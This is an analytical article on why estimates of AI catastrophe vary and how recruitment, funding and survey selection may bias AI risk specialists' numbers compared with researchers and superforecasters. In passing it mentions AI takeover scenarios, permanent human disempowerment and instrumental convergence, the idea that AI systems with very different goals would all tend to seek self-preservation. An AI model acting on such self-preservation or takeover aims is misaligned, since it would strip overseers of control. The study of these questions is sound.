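# How the narrow backgrounds of AI risk experts shape their probability estimates

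## What an expert's probability of AI catastrophe is, and what would make it biased

For years researchers have asked experts how likely it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill a large share of humanity or permanently end human control of the future. The experts' answers, nicknamed p(doom) for "probability of doom", vary enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of forecasters, gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. An AI catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within five years.

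In September Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists his figure alongside older estimates of 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites higher estimates from two insiders: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and reportedly 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

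Many of the people who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe share a profession, an employer, a country or a circle of friends. This common background might inflate the high estimates, and the habits of professional forecasters might equally push the low ones down. Understanding what such an estimate represents helps in judging both possibilities.

### What the number measures

An expert who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% is reporting a subjective probability, which is how strongly one person believes something on a scale from 0 to 1. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from past records, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes. Subjective probabilities can be defined in terms of bets. Someone whose probability of rain tomorrow is 10% should think $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and should be equally willing to buy or sell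 it at that price. For extinction the bet is only a thought experiment, since nobody would be alive to collect. The rules of probability exclude some combinations of beliefs, such as rating extinction by 2050 as more likely than a wider class of disasters that includes it. But they do not determine the right number, so one person can believe 0.1% and another 50% without either being inconsistent.

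Forecasters normally earn trust through calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely happen. Checking this takes a long series of forecasts, and no such series exists for extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making "a wild guess". It adds that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. So two people may both answer 10%, one after working through scenarios and the other to admit ignorance.

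Experts may also have different events in mind. Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also any permanent collapse or loss of control. Existential catastrophes and AI catastrophes overlap, but neither category contains the other. If an AI-designed virus killed 15% of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, that would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one. If AI systems took permanent control of the world's governments without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an AI catastrophe.

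The same expert can give very different probabilities for different outcomes. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that there was a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI being built. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* also quotes him giving a 46% chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. Lowering the threshold for harm has a far larger effect. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

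Even careful organisations blur these distinctions. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei said on stage that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and added that he hates the term p(doom). The Forecasting Research Institute describes his 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

| Who | Probability | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert | 2% | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2050 |
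| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Within ten years |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | No date given |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date given |
| Christiano | 20% | Most humans die | Ten years after powerful AI |
| Christiano | 46% | Future irreversibly spoiled | Ten years after powerful AI |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | No date given |
| Williams | 70% | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Within three years |

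Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a longer compilation of this kind, advises caution about comparing estimates directly, but some comparisons are still valid. Extinction within ten years would also count as a catastrophe before 2050, unless the deaths were spread over more than five years. If Hubinger is consistent, his answer to LEAP's question must therefore also be above 10%, at least five times the panel's median. Amodei's 25% doesn't support a similar inference, because the future could go very badly without anyone dying.

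### Medians, means and the three groups

The median of a survey is less sensitive than the mean to one extreme answer, but it can still change with which experts are surveyed. Suppose five experts answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 7% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%, and the mean, the sum divided by five, is 14%. If the most worried expert answers 90% instead of 60%, the mean rises to 20% and the median stays at 2%. If that expert stays at 60% but a second person at 60% replaces the one who answered 1%, the median rises to 7% and the mean to about 26%.

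Real answers are skewed in the same way. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean is the overall probability you would get by picking a respondent at random and believing their answer. The spread also matters when a panel's median is compared with the views of named individuals. Journalists quote people partly because their numbers are striking, and a group with a low median can include many members who agree with Hubinger.

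Those 1,321 people are AI researchers, who build or study AI systems and publish technical work about them. They are the first of three groups that recur in this literature. The survey that Kauk reanalysed comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

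AI risk specialists, including alignment researchers like Hubinger, AI policy analysts and scholars of existential risk, study the dangers of AI. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions. In a 2022 tournament, several kinds of forecaster estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk. The general experts numbered only 15, and the 95% interval around the AI experts' median was 0.49% to 10%.

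These groups are not sharply separated. Hinton is a career AI researcher whose recent public role is as a risk specialist. LEAP's "experts" include economists and policy staff. Company leaders such as Amodei fit none of the groups well, and they have a commercial stake in how people see the technology.

### Four kinds of homogeneity

A group of experts can be homogeneous in several ways. It is demographically homogeneous when its members are similar in age, gender, nationality or schooling, and professionally homogeneous when they have similar training and occupations. It is ideologically homogeneous when they have similar moral and political commitments, for example when many belong to effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement that has funded and staffed much work on AI risk. It is informationally homogeneous when they rely on the same papers, arguments and conversations.

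Demographic and informational homogeneity often occur together, but not always. A research team with members from twenty countries may have learned everything it knows about AI risk from the same dozen essays, and adding someone from a twenty-first country would do little to improve its estimates. Informational homogeneity affects probability estimates most directly, because people who reason from the same material pick up the same mistakes. Gender or nationality affects them indirectly, through such things as what a person has lived through, whom they trust or what they have read.

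Kauk's study is an almost pure case of the informational kind, with machines in place of people. He put the researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the human answers varied five times as much. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgements and likely reflect the training data, including published expert polls, and the developers' choices in aligning the models.

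### Why a difference between groups is not yet a bias

An estimate is biased when something other than evidence about the event pushes it consistently in one direction. We can detect bias in weather forecasts by comparing them with the weather that follows. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable in a similar way, by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline and then waiting for the result. Harford calls this method "not wholly satisfactory" for forecasts of everyone's death, since nobody would be left to check the result if it happened.

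Even for a lesser disaster, waiting would reveal little about which forecaster to trust. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, another puts it at 25%, and an observer today finds them equally credible. The first forecaster therefore gives a 98% chance of no catastrophe, and the second gives 75%. If 2050 arrives without one, the observer should favour the first by 98 to 75, or about 57% to 43%, which is a small change after a quarter of a century. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the second forecaster by 25 to 2.

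Differences between groups' estimates don't show which group is wrong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for AI researchers on a very similar question. The likely reasons it lists for the gap include the audience's self-selection, changes in wording and the two years between the surveys. Self-selection can explain why an audience is unusual without showing that it is mistaken, since some people may attend because they have seen evidence of the risk that others haven't.

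The same problem affects every correlation between a person's field and their estimate. People may believe AI is dangerous because they joined a field where their colleagues believe it, or they may have joined because they already believed it. They may also know more than outsiders do, and that knowledge may have led to both the belief and the career. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less inclined to agree that the risks are overstated.

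Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but the correlation is weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers), and worried people have a reason to read that literature. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. In an experiment, Field gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to establish an effect. Five minutes of reading is very different from years of study, so the result does not rule out knowledge as a cause. The most concerned respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

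### Four indirect tests

These estimates can't be scored for accuracy, so the case that they are biased has to rest on indirect signs. Four of these signs can be checked against evidence, and each could either support or weaken that case.

One way to check an estimate for bias is to reweight the sample and see whether the estimate changes. Suppose people from one country give half the answers to a survey but make up only a quarter of its sampling frame, the list of everyone who could have been invited. Reweighting counts each of their answers as half an answer and everyone else's as one and a half. If the median shifts, the sample's mix of countries was affecting it. If the median stays the same, the organisers can rule out country as a source of bias, but not traits they didn't measure, such as how worried people already were when they were invited.

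An estimate should also stay the same when a question is reworded but still describes the same event. Grace and colleagues found that 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment through loss of control over AI, but only 47% gave that much to the same outcome through AI advances of any kind, even though the second event includes the first. Chance could account for a gap that small. A large gap would mean that the estimates depend partly on the questionnaire's wording, and it would suggest an effect of background only if the wording changed some groups' estimates more than others'.

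The hardest test to run is whether estimates vary with social traits, such as friendships or politics, among people who know equally much. Differences in knowledge could not explain such variation, but knowledge is hard to measure. Field's questions included "coherent extrapolated volition", a term that the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2004 for a proposal about what advanced AI should aim at. A person may recognise the term because they are well informed or because they spend time with people who use it.

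Finally, if a group keeps missing in the same direction on near-term questions about AI, that is some reason to adjust its long-range estimates. Harford notes that smaller losses of life or money are observable and might tell us something about the larger risks. But most near-term questions concern how fast AI improves, and a forecaster can be right about the speed and wrong about the danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in LEAP puts an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and at 5% if it is rapid. By those numbers, misjudging the pace of AI could throw an estimate off by a factor of about five, but even the estimate for rapid progress is only half of Hubinger's minimum.

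## What AI risk experts have in common and how the field recruits them

In 2022, the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, which aims to keep AI from causing serious harm. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number had grown to 1,100 by 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other non-technical work. Because the field is so small and young, a few forums, training programmes and funders can influence most of the people who enter it.

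### Who the specialists are

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that men outnumbered women almost nine to one and that most respondents were under 30. Nearly all of them had answered a post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with alignment researchers, or on the Effective Altruism Forum. The survey therefore can't show how many specialists belong to the communities around these forums, and it may have missed people who don't read them. It did reach senior people, since 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

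Effective altruists are also young and mostly left of centre, but they are more evenly split between men and women. The table compares AE Studio's respondents with 2,078 effective altruists who answered a separate survey in 2024, though neither sample is random.

| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Men per woman | Almost 9 | 2.6 |
| Age | Most under 30 | Median 31 |
| Politics | About 55% progressive; four conservatives | 70% left-leaning; 4.5% right-leaning |

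More women have been trying to enter AI safety. In winter 2023–24, MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had four male fellows for every woman and twelve male mentors for every woman. The ratio of men to women among applicants fell from 4.6 to 1 that winter to 2.6 to 1 the following summer. If the trend lasts, the gender balance will even out among junior researchers long before it does among the senior people journalists quote. Female applicants were also more drawn to AI governance, and male applicants to interpretability, the study of how models work inside, so a survey of technical researchers alone will make the field look more male than it is.

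Fewer figures are available for country and degree subject. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers and funders clustering in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Computer science seems to be the usual training. Almost 30% of effective altruists who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

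AI companies and non-profits are doing a growing share of safety research as universities' share shrinks. US government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so the non-profits rely on donors, who according to Transformer very often have strong ties to effective altruism. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has directed more than $205 million since January 2024 to work on "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism doesn't come from a hostile outsider.

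Staff move between the same organizations. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it has hired from Coefficient Giving and from 80,000 Hours, a careers service with roots in effective altruism.

AI researchers in general are no more varied in gender than risk specialists. In one set of interviews with 97 AI researchers, 87 were men and eight were women. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes AI research as dominated by English-speaking men, mostly White or Asian. A shortage of women can't by itself explain why risk specialists worry more than other AI researchers do.

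The two groups differ more clearly in their funding. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that the large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. They also cite an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers, which found that the papers mostly emphasized technical performance and rarely users' rights or ethics. Industry money might lower other researchers' risk estimates, just as donors who fear AI might raise the specialists' estimates. But Casper and colleagues cite these findings to argue for regulation, and neither measures researchers' beliefs about catastrophe.

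### From forum to job

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical computer science student at an American university. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds web forums where people debate how AI will affect humanity's future. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings.

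Forums and reading groups are free to join, but they favour people who read English easily, have time to spare and enjoy long abstract arguments. People who still find the idea of an AI takeover silly after a few weeks have little reason to stay, so those who remain tend to take it seriously. LessWrong is open to anyone, but its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits only writers who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that a job in alignment isn't enough to qualify.

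Most people who want to go further in the field look for a structured programme or a job. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* covers 61 people who answered a survey about an introductory course. The vast majority planned to seek a job, an internship or a fellowship, and only two planned to seek funding.

Between 2,000 and 2,500 newcomers were due to finish a training fellowship in 2026, about twice the field's full-time workforce a year earlier. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an unsuccessful applicant to an earlier round describes spending 22 hours on the MATS application alone, including a coding test and a work test, and needing two references. Such a process selects for people with programming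 skill, free time and contacts willing to vouch for them.

Some features of the fellowships counteract narrow recruitment. MATS pays a stipend of $19,200, provides housing and helps with US visas, which opens the programme to people without savings or US citizenship. In summer 2026 it also replaced selection by each mentor's team with a central review that hid some details about applicants.

Three quarters of the people who completed MATS before 2026 now work in the field. When MATS asked alumni what had helped them, they named professional connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills, though the more engaged alumni were probably more likely to answer. Graduates of Pivotal, a smaller fellowship that accepts about 3% of applicants, have gone on to the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and a fellowship at Anthropic. People who don't do a fellowship can still enter the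 field, but with fewer professional contacts.

Grants support people who have neither a company salary nor a university post. Only a few dozen people worldwide make grants for AI safety, so a handful of them can decide which projects go ahead. Even if grantmakers don't require any particular belief, grants still filter who enters the field, because people who consider the danger negligible rarely ask for money to study it.

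Employers in the field also prefer people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently recruited for his own team, told Transformer that checking a stranger takes far more effort than choosing an acquaintance. Organisations will hire accountants and lawyers from outside, but they usually want programme managers and strategists who know the field and share its mission. Environmental charities do much the same. But hiring this way leaves an organisation with few staff who think the danger is small, which raises the average estimate among its staff even if nobody changes their mind after joining.

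### How a community produces its beliefs

Ahmed and colleagues looked beyond recruitment to how the community sustains itself. In a qualitative study, they used the sociological concept of an epistemic culture, meaning the habits and institutions through which a field decides what it knows. They examined four places where this happens: forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

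Ahmed and colleagues concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that dangerous AI is near makes the problem look urgent, which attracts money and recruits, and some recruits go on to write the next forecasts. Ahmed and colleagues therefore treat forecasting as one of the ways the community spreads its ideas, though a forecaster might regard it as an outside check on those ideas.

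Prizes can work in a similar way. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its probability estimates about AI. Entrants could argue for higher or lower estimates, but they were judged mainly on whether they changed the fund's mind, so they had good reason to argue in terms its staff already accepted. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt that November.

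The study covers one community and deliberately excludes others, including researchers on AI ethics, who concentrate on present harms such as discrimination. It therefore can't show that people in AI safety train, fund, review and hire one another more than people in other fields do. Academic economists, for example, also do all four.

Ahmed and colleagues call AI safety an epistemic community, a term the political scientist Peter Haas popularised in 1992. Haas meant a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy aims. AI safety fits parts of this definition well. Its members want to prevent catastrophe, and roughly two thirds of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or slowing AI development.

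They agree less on causes. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Members of the field can also overestimate how much they agree. Most alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did.

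The field's standards of evidence are harder to judge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers for outside verification. None cited an independent replication, audit or attack on its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. One person coded the papers, and with a sample of only ten, the true share with outside verification could be as high as 28%.

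A community with a shared outlook can still be right. Haas's cases included the atmospheric scientists who rightly pressed for controls on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those scientists could point to measurements of the ozone layer. AI risk specialists can measure some worrying behaviour in today's models, but they have no comparable measurement of the catastrophe they fear.

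### Who counts as an expert

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for the ways scientists separate their work from what they consider non-science, often to protect their authority, funding or independence. Mainstream AI researchers separated their work from alignment research in this way for years. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had considered the subject "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

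Casper and colleagues quote two sceptics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate predictions. If they are right, nobody is an expert on that probability. Alignment researchers, meanwhile, restrict their own circle by admitting people to the Alignment Forum only if existing members trust them.

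These boundaries determine whose estimates an organiser collects. A panel of people who publish at machine learning conferences will have different members from one made up of people whom Alignment Forum users trust, and both could fairly be called expert panels.

The line between AI safety and AI ethics is equally contested. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field in ways that conflict with the simple view that any research meant to reduce AI's harms belongs to AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety tradition to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who approached advanced AI as an existential risk, and finds that effective altruism heavily influenced its later development.

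In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that tying safety to existential risk may shut out researchers with other motives. They reviewed 383 papers, most peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, an ordinary engineering problem. This result is partly due to their method, because they searched for words such as "robust" and left out forum posts.

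In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to help classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it central. The definitions partly explain this result, because each paper could have only one main subject and the classification put discrimination under ethics. That objection applies less to another finding, that only three of 254 papers about race described racial harm as a safety issue. Experts on discrimination and experts on catastrophe seldom use each other's vocabulary, and a survey of "AI safety experts" will mostly reach the experts on catastrophe.

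### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

*Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticised the study of existential risk from within. They argued that the field's most influential framework, which they called the techno-utopian approach, rests on three moral commitments that most people don't share. Transhumanism favours using technology to transform human beings. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a much larger population of happy people is much better. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in today's decisions.

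Such commitments can change a probability estimate by changing what counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives for a million years in peace and comfort but never develops advanced technology or settles other planets. Most people would call that a success, but someone who accepts all three commitments may call it an existential catastrophe because a vast and valuable future never happened. An expert who counts it as one will give a higher probability of existential catastrophe than an expert who doesn't, even if both expect exactly the same events. Values can't affect the estimate in this way when a question is defined by the number of deaths, as the LEAP panel's question is.

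Cremer and Kemp also objected more broadly that the framework sorts dangers into separate hazards, such as AI or engineered pandemics, and neglects what analysts of other disasters study, including how vulnerable societies are to a shock. They wanted researchers to separate the ethics of extinction from the analysis of how it might happen, recruit more varied colleagues and give the public a say in policy. These objections don't imply that existing estimates are too high, since an analyst who ignores society's vulnerabilities could just as easily underestimate the danger.

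Cremer also wrote that senior scholars had privately warned the pair that they could lose funding for criticising effective altruism's central figures. If such fears are common, researchers will appear to agree more in their published work than they actually do.

One reply is that people can worry about extinction without being longtermists. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive today, justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes. A second reply is that longtermism is less common among effective altruists than the criticism suggests. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and respondents as a group rated AI risk as less promising to work on than global health or animal welfare. However, AE Studio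 observes that the movement's money follows the priorities of large funders, who rank existential risk higher than ordinary members do. Those funders pay for much of the recruitment into AI safety, so their views matter more there than the average member's.

### Concern outside the original network

Several of the most prominent people worried about AI were not recruited this way. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell made their names in mainstream AI research decades before AI safety had fellowships or wealthy donors. Hinton has attributed his alarm in 2023 largely to comparing how digital systems learn with how brains do, an argument from his own field. Their careers show that not everyone who fears AI does so because a movement trained them to. They could still have been influenced by the same sources as the movement's recruits, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller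 in 2014 and helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

Bengio now chairs an international report on AI safety whose advisory panel draws on 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Hinton and Russell, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Narayanan, who rejects probability estimates altogether. Their presence shows that the subject has become respectable, but it doesn't commit any of them to a probability estimate. The specialist network is still well represented among the writers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and SaferAI, and from Stanford, Harvard and Cambridge.

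Machine learning conferences have changed even faster. By Silva's count, safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,300. Many of their authors must have come from outside the old network, because the whole field had only about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025. But a paper's topic is weak evidence of its author's fears. Someone may study how to interpret or secure a model because the problem is interesting or because a company needs the answer.

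In 2026 the specialists also turned to the wider public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares in Berkeley in February. Sanders broadens the movement politically, but he adds little independent evidence about the risk because he heard the case from two of its best-known advocates. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March drew at most a couple of hundred people, nearly all white and mostly men. Voters have many other complaints about AI, such as lost jobs and surveillance, and in a 2025 poll every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

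## How selection into the field and into surveys moves the numbers

AI safety's forums, fellowships and employers mostly attract people who already take the danger seriously. This produces a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people with certain beliefs are more likely to enter a field or a sample. Surveys add another, because the people who respond may think differently from those who don't.

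### A filter that changes no minds

Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 700 put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 300 put it at 20%. Their mean is 6.7% and their median is 1%. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second become AI risk specialists, there will be 37 specialists, seven who say 1% and 30 who say 20%. Their mean is about 16.4% and their median is 20%. A journalist who surveyed only the specialists would report a median twenty times as high as that of all the researchers, even though no one changed their estimate.

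The outcome depends on how many worried people there are to begin with and how much more likely they are to join. Here there are 300 worried people for every 700 others, so if the worried are ten times as likely to join, they outnumber the others 30 to 7 among those who do. Even if they were only about 2.4 times as likely to join, they would just outnumber the others, and the median estimate would jump from 1% to 20%. The mean would then be about 10.6%.

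The effects of small filters also multiply. Suppose a newcomer has to get through a forum, a fellowship, a grant and a job, and worried people are 1.8 times as likely as unworried people to get through each stage. They are then about ten times as likely to get through all four.

These rates are invented. Measuring the real ones would mean asking students for their estimates before they chose a career and then following them for years.

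The same filter can lower estimates at AI companies. Suppose 10% of the unworried researchers take jobs there, but only 1% of the worried ones do, because most don't want to speed up a technology they fear. The companies then get 73 recruits whose mean estimate is about 1.8%. When worried employees resign, the average among the remaining staff can also fall. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Evan Hubinger gave his estimate after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns.

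Real companies don't sort people this neatly, because some people join them to make their systems safer. Hubinger still works at Anthropic. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a research scientist at Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". The views of two outspoken people don't show what the average employee thinks. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%. If companies do filter out worried people, the effect on researchers who publish must be fairly weak. But "industry" covers far more than the few companies building the most advanced systems.

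### What specialists answer

Three surveys since 2020 have put the question to people who work on AI risk. The table compares their results with answers to one of the questions Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in general.

| When | Who answered | Question, in brief | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 of 135 safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
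| May 2021 | 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk | Future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted | 30% | 40% |
| February 2026 | 59 people at a summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |

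In their 2020 survey, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe if poor use of AI left humanity permanently and drastically short of its potential, even if everyone survived. The median estimate was 5% for the next 50 years alone. When they asked respondents to assume that longtermists and effective altruists did no further work on AI safety, the median rose from 10% to 25%. Respondents evidently thought their own community's work would prevent much of the danger.

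The 2021 survey came only nine months later, yet its median was three times as high. The difference in wording should have made the 2021 estimates lower, because the 2020 question also covered deliberate misuse of AI.

The mix of respondents may be part of the explanation. The 2021 survey's author worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism. So did five of the 27 respondents who named an employer, compared with only one of 43 in 2020. The median estimate among those five was 70%, but leaving out MIRI's staff and everyone who named no employer lowers the overall 2021 median only to 26%.

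The format may also have mattered. The 2020 survey had respondents choose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could suggest that low answers are normal. The 2021 survey let respondents write any number, and some of them knew that its author thought the risk was high. Nobody has worked out how much each of these differences contributed, but the two surveys show that an organiser can get a median of 10% or 30% from the same small field, depending on whom they ask and how.

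Specialists also disagree widely. In 2021, one respondent answered 2% and another 96%. At the 2026 summit, answers ran from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 people gave 70% or more. Some of the spread came from the word "disempowerment". One person put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

One objection to all three surveys is that they sampled people already selected for concern. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* raises this objection to the 2020 survey and contrasts that survey with one from 2012 to 2014, in which Müller and Bostrom questioned 550 people with varying claims to expertise in AI. Those in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the probability of existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. The gap therefore existed more than a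 decade ago, before AI safety had much of a recruitment system.

One person who knew the 2026 summit well called its selection an echo chamber. He said the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. He guessed that the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking on AI risk. An organiser accepted that the guest list favoured one outlook but thought many guests had answered the poll before reading the essays.

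Their argument was mainly about which dangers deserve more money, and it doesn't show whether the summit's 25% is too high or too low as a summary of the field. Another commenter listed several schools of thought that differ from the summit's. Two of them, MIRI and the campaigners for a pause in AI development, would probably have raised the median, while academic machine learning researchers would probably have lowered it.

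These answers reflect both selection before people join the field and how they revise their views afterwards, which is not always towards greater worry. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said that since their first year in the field they had become less convinced of the scenario that first made it famous, in which a single hostile AI system quickly takes over the world. Some may just have moved their worry to other scenarios.

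### The AI Impacts survey

Surveying everyone who publishes on AI avoids most of these problems, because few AI researchers came to their jobs through AI safety. The research group AI Impacts ran such surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues' paper on the last two appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, but its latest answers are from October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release.

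The 2023 results from AI Impacts' survey are still the standard benchmark, and Kauk compared language models with them in November 2026. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ*, which came out after the 2023 results had reached the journal, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

AI researchers may well have become more worried since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of those surveyed said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the new result is a reason not to treat the 2023 estimates as current opinion.

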